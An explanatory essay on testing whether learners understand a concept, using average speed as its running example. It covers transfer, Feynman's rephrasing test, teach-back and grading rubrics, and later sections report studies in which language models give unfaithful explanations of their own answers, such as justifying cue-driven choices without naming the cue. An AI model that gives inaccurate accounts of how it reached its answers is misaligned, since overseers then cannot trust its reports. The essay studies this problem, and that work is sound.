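The conditional answer is the best evidence of understanding, because it shows what the average depends on. Asking for the times is nearly as good. Abstention shows much less, since a cautious learner might abstain on any difficult question. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) found that training on a single unanswerable example could make a reasoning model abstain more often, even when the example contained no mathematics. Each unanswerable question therefore needs a matching answerable version, because a learner who says "not enough information" to both has not shown that it knows which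 information matters.

### People also fail to transfer what they know

In 1980, the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published experiments that asked people how to treat a patient's inoperable stomach tumour with rays. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. Only about one person in ten thinks of this without help.

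Some participants first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are laid with mines that a large force would set off, so he sends small groups along different roads to arrive together. Across these experiments, roughly 30% of those who read the story then solved the tumour problem without further help. When the experimenters suggested using the story, the figure rose to about 75%. Many people could therefore apply the principle but did not notice that it was relevant. In a 1983 follow-up, people who compared two stories with the same solution were more likely to use it on the tumour problem without a hint.

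In 1981, Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight undergraduates who had taken a mechanics course and eight advanced physics PhD students to sort textbook problems into groups. The undergraduates mostly grouped the problems by the objects involved, such as springs or inclined planes, while the PhD students used the principle needed to solve them, such as conservation of energy. This suggests why a student who can use a principle in one problem may not think of it in the next, though sorting problems by objects doesn't prove that a student can't solve them.

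A tester should expect the same from a learner who has met average speed only in questions about cars. Suppose a shopper spends €60 on rice at €3 a kilo and another €60 on rice at €6 a kilo. The shopper gets 30 kilos for €120, so the average price is €4 a kilo. This question has the same structure as item A, but a learner who answers item A correctly may still say €4.50. The tester can then suggest that she think about the car. If she now gets €4, she understood the principle, but too narrowly to see that it applied here. If the hint makes no difference, she may know only a formula for trips.

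## Asking for an explanation in the learner's own words

A learner who gives the right price for the rice may know why the average falls below the midpoint, or may just have used a formula. A tester can ask her to explain, but she may have memorised the explanation too. Feynman described how to deal with this in a 1966 talk to science teachers in New York, published as *What is Science?*. In it, he criticises a first-grade textbook that shows a wind-up toy dog, a real dog and a motorbike and asks what makes each of them move. The answer in the teacher's edition was "energy makes it move".

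In "What Is Science?", Richard Feynman criticizes a textbook that teaches children that energy makes a wind-up toy dog move. He thought a child would learn nothing from this, because "God makes it move" would do equally well. His test is to ask learners to rephrase what they have just learned without using the new word, in this case "energy". A child who knows only the textbook answer can't do this, but one who has opened up the toy can say that winding it tightens a spring, which turns the gears as it unwinds.

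Feynman preferred the answer his father would have given, that the toy dog moves because the sun is shining. A child can object that it moved because he wound the spring. The father can then ask where the child got the strength to wind it, which leads from food to plants to sunlight. Feynman liked this answer because a child can deny it and start a discussion, whereas a child who says "I don't think energy makes it move" has nothing further to discuss.

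In *Taboo Your Words*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) recommends a stricter version for clearing up arguments, which bans the disputed word. He named it after a party game in which players get a partner to guess a word without saying it or five related words. Suppose Albert says that a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. Without the word "sound", Albert says that the tree makes the air vibrate and Barry says that nobody hears anything, and they no longer disagree. Yudkowsky also bans short synonyms and newly invented words, and asks people to describe what they can observe and the mechanism behind it.

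People can know things that are hard to put into words. Few could say what red looks like without naming a colour, for example. Skills can be hard to explain too. Feynman opened his talk with a poem about a centipede that ran happily until a toad asked it which leg came after which, and it fell into a ditch. Failing to explain how to ride a bicycle is therefore much weaker evidence of brittle understanding than failing to explain why an average speed is below the midpoint.

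### Writing the question

A tester can combine the two methods:

1. Ban the key terms and their close synonyms. Try answering under the same ban first, to make sure that it is possible.
2. Name an audience that doesn't know the terms, such as a younger pupil.
3. Ask why the fact is true as well as what it is.
4. Ask what would make the claim false.

The third step needs careful wording. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone trying to connect a phone to a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants operating instructions, not an account of radio waves. Learners may interpret a tester's question the same way, so the tester should ask explicitly for the causes of the result.

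For item A, the tester could ask:

A car travels 60 kilometres at 30 km/h and then another 60 kilometres at 60 km/h. Its average speed is 40 km/h. How would you explain to a ten-year-old why the answer is below 45, halfway between the two speeds, without using the words "average", "mean", "formula" or "weighted"? If the car still drove at 30 and 60 km/h, what would have to change for the answer to be 45 or more?

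| Part of the question | Recited answer | Answer that shows the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Why is it below 45? | You share out the whole distance over the whole time, and that comes to 40. | The slow part takes two hours and the fast part takes one, so the car is going slowly for most of the trip. |
| What would make it 45 or more? | Different distances or different times. | Driving fast for at least as long as it drives slowly. |

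The recited answer is true and avoids the banned words, but it only puts the formula into everyday language, so it would fit any trip, including one whose average is above 45. The other answer explains this particular trip and gives the exact condition that would change the result. Still, the first learner may have thought the tester wanted the calculation, so it is worth asking once more before marking the answer down.

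A pupil could also memorise the better answer. To check, the tester can ask the pupil to explain the average speed for a trip with one hour at 30 km/h and three hours at 60 km/h, which is 52.5 km/h. A pupil who is reciting may still say that the car goes slowly for most of the trip.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can often explain much less than they expect. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes their experiments. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these things worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Then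 they rated their understanding again.

In several versions of the experiment, people rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain. The effect was a moderate 0.49 standard deviations, based on figures from two of the studies. Keil (2010) adds in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that people who try to explain a lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle may come up with only one or two correct parts.

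Rozenblit and Keil found little or no such illusion for facts such as capital cities, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. A likely reason is that people can quickly check whether they know a capital by trying to recall it, but rarely work through a mechanism until somebody asks them to. The result for films is now in doubt, because Meyers found the illusion for familiar film plots, though not for common procedures, in *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* (2024).

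The fall in people's ratings of their own understanding is an imprecise measure of what they don't know. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023) that people who had tried to explain one thing, such as a zip, also lowered their ratings for things they had not explained, such as how snow forms. In one experiment, a comparison group who only copied out a description of a room also lowered their ratings, by about half as much as the people who explained something. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from rating the same thing twice.

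A tester should therefore grade the explanation itself. Asking learners to rate their understanding beforehand is still useful, because a high rating followed by a poor explanation shows that the learner was unaware of the gap. Such unawareness may become more common. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know something that they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

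### Teach-back

Hospitals use a method similar to Feynman's, called *teach-back*. After a doctor or nurse gives instructions, patients repeat them in their own words, and staff correct any mistakes. Staff may do this less often than they think. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* describes a 2019 study in which junior doctors believed they used it 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time.

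Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, tested teach-back on 483 patients leaving a Dutch emergency department. A nurse used it with about half of them. A researcher then asked all the patients about their diagnosis, treatment and follow-up appointments, and about the symptoms that should bring them back, skipping any topic the doctor had not covered. The researcher scored each answer from 1 (no comprehension) to 4 (complete comprehension). The table shows how many patients fell short of complete comprehension.

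| Incomplete answer | Standard discharge | With teach-back |
|---|---|---|
| On at least one topic, when leaving | 49.0% | 11.9% |
| On at least one topic, 2–4 days later | 53.1% | 34.1% |
| On symptoms that should bring them back, when leaving | 41.3% | 8.1% |
| On symptoms that should bring them back, 2–4 days later | 51.4% | 30.1% |

Much of the teach-back patients' early advantage may have come from rehearsal. The nurse had just gone over the same four topics with them and corrected their mistakes, so they could repeat her words to the researcher. The gap was smaller a few days later. The study also compared patients from different months rather than randomly assigning them, and the researcher knew which patients had been through teach-back. A patient's first attempt, before anyone corrects it, is the most informative answer for testing understanding.

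Reviews differ on how well teach-back works as a teaching method. A 2020 review, *Teach-back*, found that 95% of studies reported benefits, although most measured learning immediately afterwards. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* cites a later analysis of studies in adults that found no consistent effect on knowledge.

There is less evidence on whether a patient's answers predict what happens to them later. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies. In one, from 2013, heart-failure patients who gave correct teach-back answers were not significantly less likely to be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Readmission is a harsh test of the method, because heart failure can get worse even in a patient who follows every instruction.

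In another study in the review, patients learned to check their own pulse for an irregular heartbeat. Three weeks later, 94.7% were still checking every day, but only 44.7% could name a symptom of the condition. A tester who asked only about symptoms would have badly underestimated how many were following the instructions. But a patient who checks her pulse and can't name a symptom may not know when to call a doctor.

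The marking scheme can also reward learners for repeating a term they may not understand. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Hospitalization and Post-Discharge Needs*, a study of 120 hospital patients, Parikh, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2025) had doctors score answers as showing no, partial or full understanding. For a patient with heart failure, their guide gave "heart failure" as an example of full understanding, and "shortness of breath" and "swelling" as examples of partial understanding. A patient could therefore get full marks by repeating the term that Feynman would have banned. Someone who said "my heart wasn't pumping well enough, so fluid built up" would have shown more understanding, but a doctor looking for the term might have given them a lower score.

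### Explaining code in plain English

Programming teachers use a similar kind of question, called *explain in plain English*. They show students a short piece of code and ask what it does as a whole. Suppose the code takes the distances *d* and *e* and the speeds *a* and *b* for the two parts of a trip, and calculates (*d* + *e*) ÷ (*d*/*a* + *e*/*b*). A student could say that it adds the distances, divides each distance by its speed, adds the results, and divides the first total by the second. That is accurate but shows only that the student can read the symbols. A better answer is that the code finds the average speed for the whole trip.

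*Code Generation Based Grading* (2023) reports that in earlier studies, students' scores on code comprehension tests were highly correlated with how well they wrote code and how well they *traced* it (worked out step by step what a program will do). This is better evidence than there is for teach-back. But greater ability or harder work would raise all three scores, so the correlation doesn't show that an explanation reveals anything a code-writing test would miss. Even with a high correlation, some students may write good programs but describe them badly.

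The main drawback is the marking. Teachers usually have to read every answer, and the rubrics are complicated and subjective.

### Grading explanations

A rubric should list the links in the causal explanation and give marks for each link, with none for style. For item A, there are three:

1. The two parts are equally long, so the slow part takes more time.
2. The car is therefore going at 30 km/h for most of the time.
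3. A speed counts for more the longer the car drives at it, so the answer is below 45.

Consider these two answers:

- **Fluent:** When a vehicle travels at two different speeds, the lower speed naturally has a stronger influence on the journey as a whole.
- **Clumsy:** slow bit 2 hours fast bit 1 hour so its mostly going slow

A grader who goes by general impression might prefer the fluent answer, but under the rubric it gets no credit, because it never mentions time and is false for a trip that is mostly fast. The clumsy answer clearly contains the second link and at least part of the first. A rubric like this reduces the advantage of learners who write well but can't remove it, because learners still have to express the links. Someone who struggles with writing, or is working in a second language, could explain their answer aloud or draw a timeline of the trip instead.

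Graders also have to agree on how to score links that the learner only implies. In *Crowdsourcing Participatory Evaluation of Medical Pictograms Using Amazon Mechanical Turk*, two people scored what members of the public thought medical symbols meant. They agreed well overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. Many of their disagreements were about whether to infer something the person had not said. For a symbol meaning "take in the morning", for example, they gave different scores to "take upon waking up". Graders could also disagree about whether "mostly going slow", in the clumsy answer above, earns the third link. *Speak Fast, Use Jargon, and Don’t Repeat Yourself*, a trial of videos for emergency patients, dealt with this by listing in advance the partial answers that would earn half a point.

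Graders should not know who wrote an answer, how that person did on other questions, or whether the answer came before or after a lesson. The doctors in the study by Parikh and colleagues scored patients before and after explaining the instructions to them, so they may have been inclined to see an improvement. A second person independently assessed only eight patients. Agreement ranged from 0.36 to 1 (perfect) depending on the question, but eight patients are far too few for a reliable estimate.

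At least two people should therefore grade a larger sample separately. In *Testing the effects on information use by older versus younger women*, two researchers who marked open answers about hospital quality agreed on 60–79% of them at first, and on 85.5–98% after revising their marking guide. But they had discussed their scores for these same answers, which would raise agreement even if the new guide were no better. It is fairer to test the revised guide on answers that neither grader has seen. Two graders can also agree without measuring understanding, if both consistently reward the same memorised term.

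#### Automatic graders

Automatic graders can make the same mistake. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) describes a simple program from 2021 that marked plain-English explanations of code as right or wrong about as well as typical human graders. It used a *bag of words*, a record of which words an answer contains that ignores their order. Such a program can't distinguish these two sentences:

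- The car spends more time at the slow speed than at the fast speed.
- The car spends more time at the fast speed than at the slow speed.

The first is the correct answer to item A, and the second is false. A program that agrees with human graders on ordinary answers may therefore still ignore the mechanism, much as BERT did well on ordinary test questions while relying on word overlap.

*Code Generation Based Grading* tests a method for programming courses. A language model writes a program from a student's description of existing code, and the grader runs that program to see whether it behaves like the original. The resulting grades agreed moderately well with those of human graders, but the method graded line-by-line descriptions too generously, because a model can rebuild code from such a description even if the student doesn't know what the code is for.

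Language models can also grade explanations directly, as ChatGPT did in Meyers's study of the illusion of explanatory depth. He found that people's ratings of their own understanding fell more if they had overestimated their explanations more, but only for the things they had explained. This is evidence, though only indirect, that ChatGPT's grades were reasonably accurate.

A known risk is that a model may prefer longer answers. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded them with reworded copies of the same points. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in only two. These models are now old, so their results say little about current graders, but the same check is easy to repeat. Before using a model as a grader, a tester can give it some answers that people have already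 graded blind, including:

- fluent answers with no causal links
- clumsy answers with all of them
- pairs in which "slow" and "fast" have changed places
- padded copies of other answers.

The tester should compare the model's marks with the human marks separately for each type. A single agreement figure could be high just because most answers were easy to mark.

### Explanations from language models

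A student can now ask a chatbot for an explanation of average speed that avoids the banned words and suits a ten-year-old. A good explanation written at home is therefore weak evidence that the student understands the concept. Students can instead write their explanations under supervision, or answer questions about them aloud afterwards.

Fluent explanations are also weak evidence of understanding when the learner is a language model. Its training text probably contains many explanations of average speed, for readers of every age, and may well include Feynman's account of the toy dog. Banning technical terms helps less than it does with a pupil who has read one textbook, because other writers have already explained the idea without those terms. The model may also give a good explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

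A tester can make recitation harder by asking about something that nobody has explained before. For instance, the tester could define the *glim* of a trip as the total distance divided by the time taken by whichever part lasts longest. In item A, the slow part lasts two hours, so the glim is 120 ÷ 2, or 60 km/h. The tester can then ask why the glim of a trip is never lower than its average speed. Both calculations divide the same distance, but the glim divides it by the time of the longest part, which can't be more than the time of the whole trip. A model can't have memorised this explanation if the tester has just invented the word, although it may have seen similar arguments about other fractions. Each test needs a new definition to avoid contamination.

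## Checking the explanation against the learner's answers

Suppose a pupil answers 40 km/h to item A, the trip with equal distances, and says that she divided the whole distance by the whole time. A tester can ask three separate questions about her explanation:

1. Is it true?
2. Does it describe how she in fact reached her answer? If so, it is a *faithful explanation*.
3. Does it predict her next answers?

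The table shows how the answers to these questions can differ.

| What she says she did | What she did | True of average speed? | Faithful? | Predicts her answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided the whole distance by the whole time | The same | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Divided the whole distance by the whole time | Used the harmonic mean | Yes | No | Only for equal distances |
| Used the harmonic mean | The same | Only for equal distances | Yes | Yes |
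| Divided the whole distance by the whole time | Counted 30 twice and 60 once, for the hours at each speed, and divided by three | Yes | No | Yes |

In the last row, the two methods always give the same answer, so no new trip could show that her explanation is unfaithful. Accurate predictions are therefore evidence that an explanation is faithful, but not proof. Inaccurate predictions are stronger evidence that it is unfaithful, because a learner who follows the stated method should give the answers it leads to, apart from slips.

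### Predicting answers from an explanation

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, developed a procedure for the third question. They call what it measures *counterfactual simulatability*, meaning how well a reader can use an explanation to predict a model's answers to altered questions. It also works for people:

1. Ask the learner for an answer and an explanation.
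2. Write new items that the explanation should settle.
3. Show a reader the original question, the answer and the explanation. The reader predicts the learner's answer to each new item, or says that the explanation doesn't settle it.
4. Give the new items to the learner.
5. Leave out the unsettled items, and calculate how often the predictions match the learner's answers to the rest.

The reader has to predict from the explanation what the learner will say, even if it is wrong. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, the reader should predict that it will say penguins can fly too. If it then says penguins can't fly, it is right about penguins, but its explanation has failed the test. In one real case, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but then said that pork belly would not be hard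 to find there.

The third step is harder than it looks because readers can disagree about what an explanation implies. One model compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans to explain why a monkey would not outlive a person. Some readers thought this explanation implied an answer to whether turtles can outlive sharks, since the model would presumably compare lifespans again. Others thought it didn't, because it gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues told readers to predict an answer only if the explanation implied one, and to use their own knowledge only to fill gaps. Two readers still agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.50.

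Filling gaps can also make a faithful explanation look unfaithful. If a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, the reader will predict that it answers "yes" for pigs. But if the model wrongly classifies pigs as herbivores, it could answer "no" while following its own rule exactly.

On yes/no questions that needed several facts, the readers' predictions matched the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 77% to 84% of the time. To check that the measure could detect bad explanations, the researchers made models justify the answer they had rejected, and the match rate fell from 83% to 38%. People also rated how plausible each explanation was, but the ratings had almost no correlation (0.02 or less) with how well the explanation predicted answers, so a tester can't judge an explanation by how convincing it sounds.

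Guessing on yes/no questions would already give a match of about 50%, so 80% or so is less impressive than it seems. A reader who had seen only the model's first answer might do better than guessing. The study did not measure how well readers predicted without the explanation, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped.

### A worked example

Ana and Ben both answer 40 to item A, and both use the harmonic mean for every trip. Ana says, "I divided the whole distance by the whole time." Ben says, "I multiplied the speeds, doubled the result and divided by the sum of the speeds." The tester gives a reader these explanations and four new items.

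| New item | Prediction for Ana | Prediction for Ben | Answer from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal distances at 20 and 80 km/h | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Equal distances at 40 and 60 km/h | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Equal times at 30 and 60 km/h | 45 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 km at 30 km/h, then 120 km at 60 km/h | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| **Hit rate** | **2 of 4** | **4 of 4** | |

The tester also needs a baseline. A second reader, who knows only that both pupils answered 40 to item A, would probably assume that they understand average speed and predict the right answer every time. That gives a hit rate of 2 out of 4 for each pupil. Ana's explanation therefore did not improve the first reader's predictions, while Ben's made them all correct.

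Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express this as the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (hit rate with explanation − hit rate without) ÷ (1 − hit rate without)

Ana's gain is (0.5 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0 and Ben's is (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 1. A negative gain would mean the explanation made the predictions worse.

Ben's explanation would score zero on the rubric in the previous section because it leaves out time, but the tester can see from it exactly which shortcut he uses. Ana uses the same shortcut, but the tester can't see that from her explanation, which would impress most teachers.

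The result depends heavily on the choice of items. With only the first two, which are not probes for the harmonic mean, both pupils would have a hit rate of 100%. Four items are also too few for a real test, because one slip changes the hit rate by 25 percentage points.

### People's accounts of their own choices

Ana may sincerely believe her explanation. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people often can't observe the mental processes behind their judgements, and instead report a cause that seems plausible.

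In their best-known experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop were asked, in what looked like a consumer survey, which of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position might have affected it, virtually everyone said no, and they usually looked worried by the question.

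The main reply is that position may not have been the reason for anyone's choice. As Newell and Shanks (2014) explain in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, people looked at the stockings from left to right. Suppose they preferred each new pair as long as it was no worse than the one before. Because the stockings were identical, a shopper following this rule would always choose the pair on the far right, while thinking only about quality. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller first made this argument in 1978.

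The reply shows that "quality" could be an honest answer, but that doesn't make it a good explanation. If a shopper praises the knit of the fourth pair, a reader would expect her to choose that pair even if it were on the left. The results suggest that many shoppers would not have. Under Newell and Shanks's proposed rule, she would again have chosen the last pair. Nisbett and Wilson didn't ask about such a rule, so nobody knows how many shoppers could have described it.

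The experiment was also an unusually hard test. A commentary published with Newell and Shanks's article points out that the stockings were identical, so people had no good reason to prefer any of them, and asking for a reason almost guaranteed a false one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well people report their reasons when they have good ones.

#### Comparing people with observers

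Nisbett and Wilson's second argument uses a baseline much like the one for Ana and Ben. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file about a job applicant and rated her intelligence, her flexibility, her likely sympathy towards clients and how much they liked her. Different versions of the file included or left out details such as her good looks, her excellent academic record or a cup of coffee she had spilled. The women then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other participants, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect someone's ratings.

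For intelligence, the women's accounts correlated at 0.94 with the true effects, but the observers' guesses did so at 0.98. For the other three ratings, the women's accounts were almost useless (correlations from −0.31 to 0.14), and the observers did no better. The women may have been applying common beliefs about what makes someone seem intelligent, without remembering how they had made their own judgements. But the experiment varied only five things, so each correlation is based on very few data points.

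Later research is more favourable to people's self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. Each option had nine features, such as size or kitchen quality for a home. People then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reported weights with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films.

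Observers who saw all of a person's choices and were paid for accuracy estimated that person's weights less accurately than the person did. This suggests that people had information about their own choices that observers couldn't get by watching. People were less good at reporting how they had combined the features. Only 35–47% got the whole method right, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. The researchers had also told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, which pupils in an ordinary test may not do.

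Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, offer a way to reconcile these results. People can report information they were attending to, but have to guess when asked about something they never noticed. A tester should therefore ask about one particular item, during the work or straight afterwards. "What did you work out first?" is better than "Did you think about the time?", because a pupil can say yes to the second without remembering anything. If she replies that the slow part took two hours, the tester can compare that step with her working.

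### Explanations that language models give of themselves

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested models' explanations by planting cues that pushed them towards particular answers. In one test, the right answer to every worked example was option A. Models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern, much as the shoppers did not mention position. Mayne and colleagues say that such cues now sway models less often. The test therefore finds fewer failures in newer models, but this doesn't show that their explanations have become more faithful.

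Anthropic found a different kind of mismatch in 2025, when its researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the total while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

That explanation correctly describes how to add, so it predicts the right answer to any sum and would have a high hit rate whenever the model added correctly. It is still unfaithful, but only the model's mistakes might reveal that. For example, 32 + 46 needs no carrying, so forgetting to carry could not produce 68 or 88 instead of 78, but a bad estimate of the size could. For most purposes a tester can ignore this kind of unfaithfulness, because the model can both add and explain addition. It matters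 more to someone using the explanation to find out what the model is doing.

#### Newer models

Mayne and colleagues tested whether models' explanations predict their behaviour, using 18 models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered yes/no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted how each would answer a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The similar cases came from real data and differed from the originals in at most two features, such as the patient's age and blood pressure.

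Explanations improved the predictions for every model. By the formula above, the gain was 11% to 37% of the possible improvement, or 4 to 11 percentage points in the hit rate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used a similar design, with both people and models making predictions before and after seeing an explanation, and also found that explanations helped.

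But a useful explanation need not come from self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues repeated the test with explanations written by models from other families that had given the same answer. These were nearly as useful:

| Models tested | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
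| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were reliably better than another model's in every family, so they probably contain some information that an outsider lacks. But another model's explanations produced roughly nine tenths of the gain. Most of the value seems to come from stating a plausible reason for the answer, as Nisbett and Wilson suspected of people.

For each model, between 6% and 15% of cases were what the researchers call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one, a self-driving car had to either continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. Under its stated principle, it would have continued in both cases, so the victims' sex must have influenced at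 least one answer, unless the model was simply inconsistent.

A learner's answers can be hard to predict partly because they are inconsistent. Qwen3-32B sometimes answers the same question differently, so even someone who knew its most likely answer to every question could have achieved only 78% of the possible improvement in prediction. Its explanations achieved 36%, so most of the shortfall from 100% has another cause. A tester can check for inconsistency by giving some items twice before attributing the errors to the explanation.

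These questions asked for judgements about patients, employees and moral dilemmas, and many had no certain answer. The gain was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas. The results show that explanations can help predict what a model will do. A tester would still have to check separately whether the model's explanation of average speed predicts its calculations.

### Stated rules in abstract puzzles

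Explanations can also reveal a shortcut behind a right answer, as Ben's did. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) used them this way with ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each is based on a simple concept, such as "inside" or "above", and is meant to be easy for people.

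The researchers gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for the finished grid and the rule. They then sorted the rules by hand, according to whether each captured the intended concept, fitted the examples in some other way, or was wrong.

Suppose the intended rule is to remove the top object, but the top object happens to be red in every grid. A model that removes the red object will produce the right grid, and only its stated rule will show that it missed the concept. Beger, Mitchell and colleagues found that when the models received the grids as text, even the best ones often relied on this kind of shortcut, considerably more than people did. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability to abstract.

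When the models received the grids as images, they produced far fewer correct grids, but many of their rules still captured the intended concept. A tester who looked only at the grids would instead have underestimated how often the models found the concept, because they sometimes found it but failed to apply it.

Both conclusions depend on the rules being faithful to the models' reasoning. The researchers treated them as good evidence of that reasoning because they almost always fitted the grids that the models produced, including the wrong ones. That is reassuring, but fitting existing grids is an easier test than predicting new answers, because a model can write a rule to suit a grid it has already made. A better check would be to give the model a new grid with the red object at the bottom. If it follows the rule "remove the red object", it should get the puzzle wrong.

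### When the explanation and the answers disagree

Suppose a third pupil, Carla, says that average speed is the whole distance divided by the whole time, but answers 45 to item A and to several similar trips. Before drawing a conclusion from the mismatch, the tester should rule out some simpler causes:

- The reader made the wrong prediction from her explanation.
- She answers the same item differently from one day to the next.
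- She changed her method after giving the explanation, perhaps because explaining it made her notice a mistake.
- She followed her stated method and made a slip in the arithmetic.

If none of these applies, the mismatch shows that Carla can state the rule without using it. It doesn't show whether she understands the rule. She may have memorised the sentence, or she may understand it and take the midpoint out of habit whenever she sees two speeds. Similarly, if someone solves every problem but can't explain any of them, the mismatch doesn't show whether they understand.

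Enough learners define a concept correctly and then fail to apply it that testers need specific probes for this problem. The tester should record the explanation and the answers as separate results. A theorem by Leyton-Brown and Shoham allows a learner with a good explanation to get credit for questions she hasn't tried, but Carla shouldn't get that credit for untried trips, because her answers show that she doesn't follow her own explanation. If she only has to calculate average speeds, her wrong answers matter more than her explanation. If her teacher is deciding what to teach her next, the explanation matters too, because a pupil who already knows the rule may only need practice in noticing when to use it.

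## Asking the learner to produce, recognise and repair examples

Carla can state the rule for average speed, but she answers 45 km/h to item A. To investigate a mismatch like this, a tester can ask the learner to work with examples of a concept instead of describing it. There are four main tasks:

- **Classify:** say whether a given case is an example of the concept.
- **Produce:** make up an example that also meets some extra conditions.
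- **Produce a near miss:** make up a case that almost qualifies but doesn't.
- **Edit:** turn a non-example into an example.

For average speed, a suitable concept is a trip whose average is exactly halfway between its two speeds. When the speeds differ, this happens only if the car spends the same total time at each. The table shows a question of each kind, with the answer a learner would probably give if she thought the average was always the midpoint.

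| Task | Question | Correct answer | Answer from the midpoint rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce | Describe a trip of 180 km, partly at 30 km/h and partly at 60 km/h, that averages 45 km/h. Give the distances. | 60 km at 30 km/h and 120 km at 60 km/h | Any split, such as 90 km at each speed |
| Near miss | Change one distance in your trip so that the average is slightly above 45 km/h. | Make the fast part longer, for example 150 km | It can't be done |
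| Edit | A car drives 60 km at 30 km/h and 60 km at 60 km/h. Change one distance, if necessary, to make the average 45 km/h. | Cut the slow part to 30 km or extend the fast part to 120 km | No change needed |
| Classify | Which of these averages 45 km/h: 60 km at each speed, or 30 km at 30 km/h and 60 km at 60 km/h? | Only the second trip | Both |

The production question asks for distances because a learner who tends to split trips equally might answer a question about times with two hours at each speed and be right by accident. Fixing the total at 180 km makes it harder to repeat a textbook example. A learner who always uses the harmonic mean will say that no such trip exists, since that formula gives 40 km/h for these speeds whatever the distances.

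Asking a learner to classify examples lets the tester choose awkward cases. Suppose a car drives for an hour at 30 km/h, two hours at 60 km/h and another hour at 30 km/h. The three parts look unbalanced, but the car spends two hours at each speed, so its average speed is the mean of the two, 45 km/h. However, a learner can guess the answer to a yes/no question. She is much less likely to produce a correct example by guessing, but when she makes up her own she can pick the simplest case and avoid the awkward ones.

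### Concept definition and concept image

Tall and Vinner (1981), in *Concept Image and Concept Definition in Mathematics*, distinguish the *concept definition*, the words that specify a concept, from the *concept image*, everything a person associates with it, including pictures, properties and procedures. A child who has only subtracted positive numbers may have an image in which subtraction always makes a number smaller. Different questions bring different parts of the image to mind, so people can hold contradictory ideas without noticing.

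In one questionnaire, 14 of 36 new mathematics students at an English university gave 2 as the limit of 1 + 0.9 + 0.09 + …, but said that 0.999… is less than 1. These answers contradict each other, because the sum is 1 + 0.999…. In a later test, the students had to write some decimals as fractions, with 0.333… just before 0.999…. Thirteen of the 14 now said that 0.999… equals 1. One student multiplied a third by three and wrote "rubbish".

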